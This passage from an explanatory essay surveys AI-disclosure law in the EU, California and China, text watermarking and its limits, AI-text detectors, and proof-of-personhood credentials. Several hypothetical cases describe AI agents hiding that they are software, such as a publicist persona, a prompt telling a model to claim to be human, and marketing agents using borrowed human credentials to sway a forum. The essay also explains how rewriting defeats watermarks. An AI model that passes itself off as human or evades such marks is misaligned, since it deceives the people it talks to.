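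The Commission sets a fairly high standard for the first duty. A line in the terms and conditions doesn't count, and neither does calling a chatbot an "assistant". One prominent notice is usually enough, but AI companions and systems that deal with children will probably need periodic reminders. A system must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks. A commercial chatbot with the prompt from the Finnish Turing test, which instructed the model to answer "human", would break that rule.

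Agents have to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. A provider often can't predict whom an agent will interact with, so the Commission wants agents built to identify themselves wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. An agent that calls itself "Sally from accounts" would have to tell a supplier that it is software and which company it is acting for.

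The first duty in Article 50 does not apply when a person reviews what the AI wrote and sends it herself. If an AI agent wrote to journalists as the publicist "June Barton", the duty would require a notice. It would not require one if someone at the agency checked and sent each AI draft, although the journalists would be just as wrong about who June Barton was. Most of the AI text on LinkedIn falls outside this duty for the same reason.

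The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not delay the duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI. It gave providers until 2 December 2026 to comply with the duty to mark AI-generated content, but only for systems already on the market before 2 August.

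National authorities enforce Article 50 together with the EU's AI Office, and anyone can complain to them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for small firms. No authority appears to have fined anyone under the article yet, but it has applied for only four months.

On 2 December the EU also began to enforce an outright ban on AI systems that make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). This is the closest European law comes to Dennett's ban on making fakes, but it protects the person whose likeness is copied. Article 50 still allows a company to sell an avatar of a person who never existed, as long as the avatar discloses that it is AI.

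### California and China

California's bot-disclosure law, SB 1001, took effect in July 2019. It forbids misleading people about a bot's artificial identity only when the aim is to sell them something or influence their vote, so it did not cover a bot that offered only friendship. National Law Review's *WHEN AI FEELS HUMAN* (2026) describes the law too broadly, as covering any bot that communicates with a person in California.

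The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) closed that gap for companion chatbots from January 2026. The operator must give a clear notice if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human. If the operator knows a user is a minor, the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22602* also requires a reminder, at least every three hours of continuous use, that the companion is not human and that it is time for a break. Few conversations probably last that long, since people used the chatbot only lightly in the trial by Fang and colleagues.

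People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, but the law sets no civil penalties, according to the Daily Journal. Enforcement therefore depends on users, and those who still believe their companion is human have no reason to sue.

A second law, SB 1119, goes beyond disclosure. The governor signed it on 10 September 2026, and it is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) lists its requirements for users under 18. Companion chatbots must by default limit them to one hour of continuous use and two hours a day, though parents can change the settings. Companies must also have measures to stop chatbots from encouraging children to rely on them for emotional support, and must undergo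 independent safety audits. These provisions address premise 3, because they restrict what a chatbot does even when a child knows it is a chatbot.

China gives platforms a larger role than European law, which only encourages them to preserve the marks. Under Chinese labelling measures in force since September 2025, companies that generate content with AI must attach a visible label where it could mislead people and a hidden one in the file's data. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn readers when they find it or otherwise suspect that a post is AI-generated. This is closer to Dennett's approach, which also relied on an intermediary between the sender and the reader to give the warning. The measures also reduce privacy, because a provider that omits the visible label at a user's request must keep a record of who received the content for at least six months.

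The Chinese regulator enforces its rules through campaigns. It reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse. That campaign began before the labelling measures took effect and covered many other offences, so it is poor evidence of how well the labels work.

In December 2025 the regulator also published draft rules for humanlike AI services. The draft required companies to tell users they were dealing with AI and to remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use. It forbade companies to make replacing social interaction a design goal. That clause addresses the worry about companions that users know are AI more directly than anything in Article 50, though a company's goal would be hard to prove.

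### How a watermark works, and where it fails

The marks that European law now requires are invisible to readers in text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains the method, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. A language model writes one word at a time and often has several equally good candidates, such as "overcast" and "grey" in a sentence about the weather. The choice between them normally depends on a random number, but with a watermark it depends on a secret key and the preceding few words. Anyone who has the key can then check whether the word choices fit it.

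A simplified example shows why length and editing matter so much. Suppose a passage contains 40 choices between two equally good words. Text from the watermarked model fits the key in all 40. A human writer, who knows nothing of the key, fits it about half the time by luck. If the detector flags any passage with at least 32 fits, it wrongly flags human text with a probability of

$$\sum_{k=32}^{40} \binom{40}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{40} \approx 0.00009$$

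or about once in 11,000 passages. When someone rewrites part of an AI text, the rewritten choices fit only by luck, like a human's.

| Passage with 40 choices | Average number that fit the key | Chance that the detector flags it |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 20 | 0.009% |
| AI, unedited | 40 | 100% |
| AI, a quarter of the choices rewritten | 35 | 99% |
| AI, half rewritten | 30 | 25% |
| AI, three quarters rewritten | 25 | 0.8% |

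A real watermark is weaker than this, because the candidate words are rarely equally good and changing one word also disrupts the test for the words after it. Short messages are even harder to test. A chat message with five such choices would match the key completely by chance one time in 32, so even a perfect match would be weak evidence.

Watermarking also needs places in the text where more than one word would fit. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", only one word is correct, so facts and computer code carry little of the mark. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that drafters of the EU's code of practice on marking set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, because watermarking can harm the quality of shorter texts. Most chat messages are much shorter. A platform could pool a month of messages from one account and test them together,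 but only if it had access to the keys.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers who use Claude to tidy or translate their own drafts could leave an AI watermark in them. Anthropic replied in effect that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words to detect, while a translation carries the full watermark because Claude chooses every word. A letter written by a person and translated by Claude may therefore test positive, while a chatbot's one-line messages may go undetected. The watermark is evidence of who chose the words, which can differ from who is taking part in the conversation.

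Ordinary readers can't yet test text for Claude's watermark. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, text detection is available only to certain organisations, such as regulators, the media, fact-checkers and researchers. The detection key recognises only Claude's text, so someone wondering whether a pen friend is an AI would need a separate test for every company's models. About 190 organisations have signed the EU code, but a person who runs a freely available model on her own computer controls how it picks words and can leave the watermark out. Claude attaches a signed note about their origin to pictures and other files. Anyone can read the note with a free tool, but taking a screenshot removes it.

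Detection software of the kind that Pew used doesn't need a key. It looks for habits of style, so it can examine text from many companies' models. Jabarian and Imas found that the best products make few mistakes on long, unedited text, but the worst can wrongly flag most human text. Detectors also make more mistakes with some writers than with others. In a 2023 test by Weixin Liang and colleagues, seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers, whose plainer vocabulary resembled a model's. If people keep picking up phrases from chatbots, detectors may have similar trouble with everyone's writing.

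### Proof of personhood

Since a counterfeiter can always leave a mark off the fakes, the alternative is to do what mints do and mark the genuine article. Proof of personhood is a credential showing that an account belongs to a real human, ideally without revealing which one. The idea is older than modern chatbots, but the version that shaped the current debate comes from a 2024 paper on "personhood credentials" by Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues. It works roughly like this:

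1. **Issue.** A woman goes to an issuer, such as a government office or a company, and shows something an AI can't easily produce, such as a passport or her own body.
2. **One per person.** The issuer checks that it hasn't given her a credential before. Her phone creates a secret key, and the issuer adds the matching public key to its list of valid credentials.
3. **Proof.** When a website asks whether she is human, her phone proves that it holds the secret key to some entry on the list without showing which entry. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
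4. **One account per site.** Her phone also combines the secret key with the site's name to produce a code. The same site always gets the same code, so it notices if she opens a second account. Another site gets a different code, so the two can't compare records to follow her around.

If the system works, an operator can no longer create a thousand "people" at almost no cost. This would block premise 2 for undisclosed agents, and no one would have to judge whether a message sounds human. Issuers must still keep out fraud at the first step. A person could also collect one credential from each issuer, so Adler and colleagues want to limit the number per person while still letting people choose among issuers.

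The best-known deployment is World, from a company that OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded. Its device, the Orb, photographs a person's irises and compares the resulting code with those of earlier users. In May 2025, World opened in six American cities, and the dating app Tinder announced a trial in Japan. That month, Kenya's High Court ordered the company to delete the biometric data it had collected there. World had by then verified about 12 million people worldwide, a large number for a new credential but a tiny share of internet users, so few websites could require it without losing most of their visitors.

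Governments may reach more people through digital identity wallets. EU countries have until the end of 2026 to offer their citizens one of these apps, which can prove a single fact, such as the holder's age, without sharing the rest of her documents. In its guidelines, the European Commission suggests that the wallets could also hold credentials showing what an AI agent is and what its owner has authorised it to do.

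### A borrowed credential

Suppose a marketing firm pays Maria, a student, $20 a month to let its AI agent use her valid credential. The agent opens an account on a forum for verified members and proves, truthfully, that the account's credential belongs to one real human, so the forum marks the account as verified. The cryptography has worked correctly, but it can only show that an issuer once met Maria and can't show who is typing now.

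Maria's credential gets the firm only one account. To hold 5% of the accounts, it needs 500 people like her, at a total of $10,000 a month. If its agents post six times as often as everyone else, they supply about 24% of what members read, which is around the tipping point in Centola's experiments. If the forum also allows every account the same number of posts, the firm needs about 2,400 lenders to supply that 24%, at $48,000 a month. That cost would deter a small-time spammer, but a government or a large company might consider it a bargain, and its agents would now carry a badge that makes people trust them more.

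The forum could ask for a fresh face scan every day, but Maria can look at her phone each morning and hand the session back to the agent. An issuer could cancel the credentials of people it catches lending them. That threat works better on people who need their credential for other things than on people who are poor or never go online, and the firm would presumably buy from the latter.

Some credential lending is also legitimate. Maria may want an agent to book her train tickets, and the railway may want to know that a real customer is behind the request. A separate credential for "an agent acting for one verified human" would meet both needs and satisfy the Commission's demand that agents disclose whom they act for. It would also give honest users less reason to lend their own credentials, though the marketing firm would still prefer to use Maria's.

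### What verification costs

Every check that keeps machines out also keeps out some people. According to the World Bank, around 800 million people have no official proof of identity. Others have a passport but no smartphone, or have good reasons not to let a company scan their eyes. If a forum has 1,000 human members and 50 undisclosed agents, and 5% of the humans can't or won't get a credential, strictly requiring one would shut out 50 people along with the 50 agents.

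Requiring people to prove they are human can also weaken their anonymity. A zero-knowledge proof hides the holder's identity from websites, but an issuer that checked her passport knows she has a credential, and a government can make a site ask for her name as well. From 2007, South Korea used a cruder system that required large websites to verify the identities of people who posted comments. In 2011 hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users from one internet company, and in 2012 the Constitutional Court struck the rule down as a violation of free speech. A well-designed credential would have given the hackers much less to steal, but people who write about an abusive husband or a corrupt mayor have to trust the design, and few of them can check it.

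Schliesser's warning that fear of deception could lead to constant surveillance applies to efforts to keep people and machines distinguishable. People already accept passwords, two-factor verification, identity cards and passport controls, and each new fraud is a reasonable argument for another check. The danger is greatest where checks become universal. A bank has more reason to demand proof than a gardening forum, and a credential that is harmless at the bank could be oppressive if every site required it.

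Some institutions can distinguish people from machines without new technology by requiring people to appear in person. Schliesser notes that politicians still vote in person and couples still attend their own weddings. A commenter on his essay pointed out that school boards moved their meetings to Zoom during the pandemic, and that some people still want to take part online. Requiring attendance in person would keep undisclosed AI agents out of such meetings, but it would also exclude parents who can't find a babysitter.

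### Agents that hide nothing

Leonardo Borges's friends knew what Liv, the agent in his group chats, was and whose it was, so it could have satisfied nearly every rule described so far. They still came to treat it as a member of the group. A watermarked essay can still nudge its reader towards the model's opinions, and telling people that a partner is an AI reduces their sense of closeness only somewhat, if at all.

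Disclosure gives people a choice they lacked before, and some will choose to stop using the AI. Those who continue need different protection, such as limits on flattery, control over what an agent remembers, or a person responsible for checking its work. Adam's Law and the Chinese draft begin to address this need through regulation. But California's time limits apply only to children, so an adult who has read the notice can still talk to an AI companion all day.
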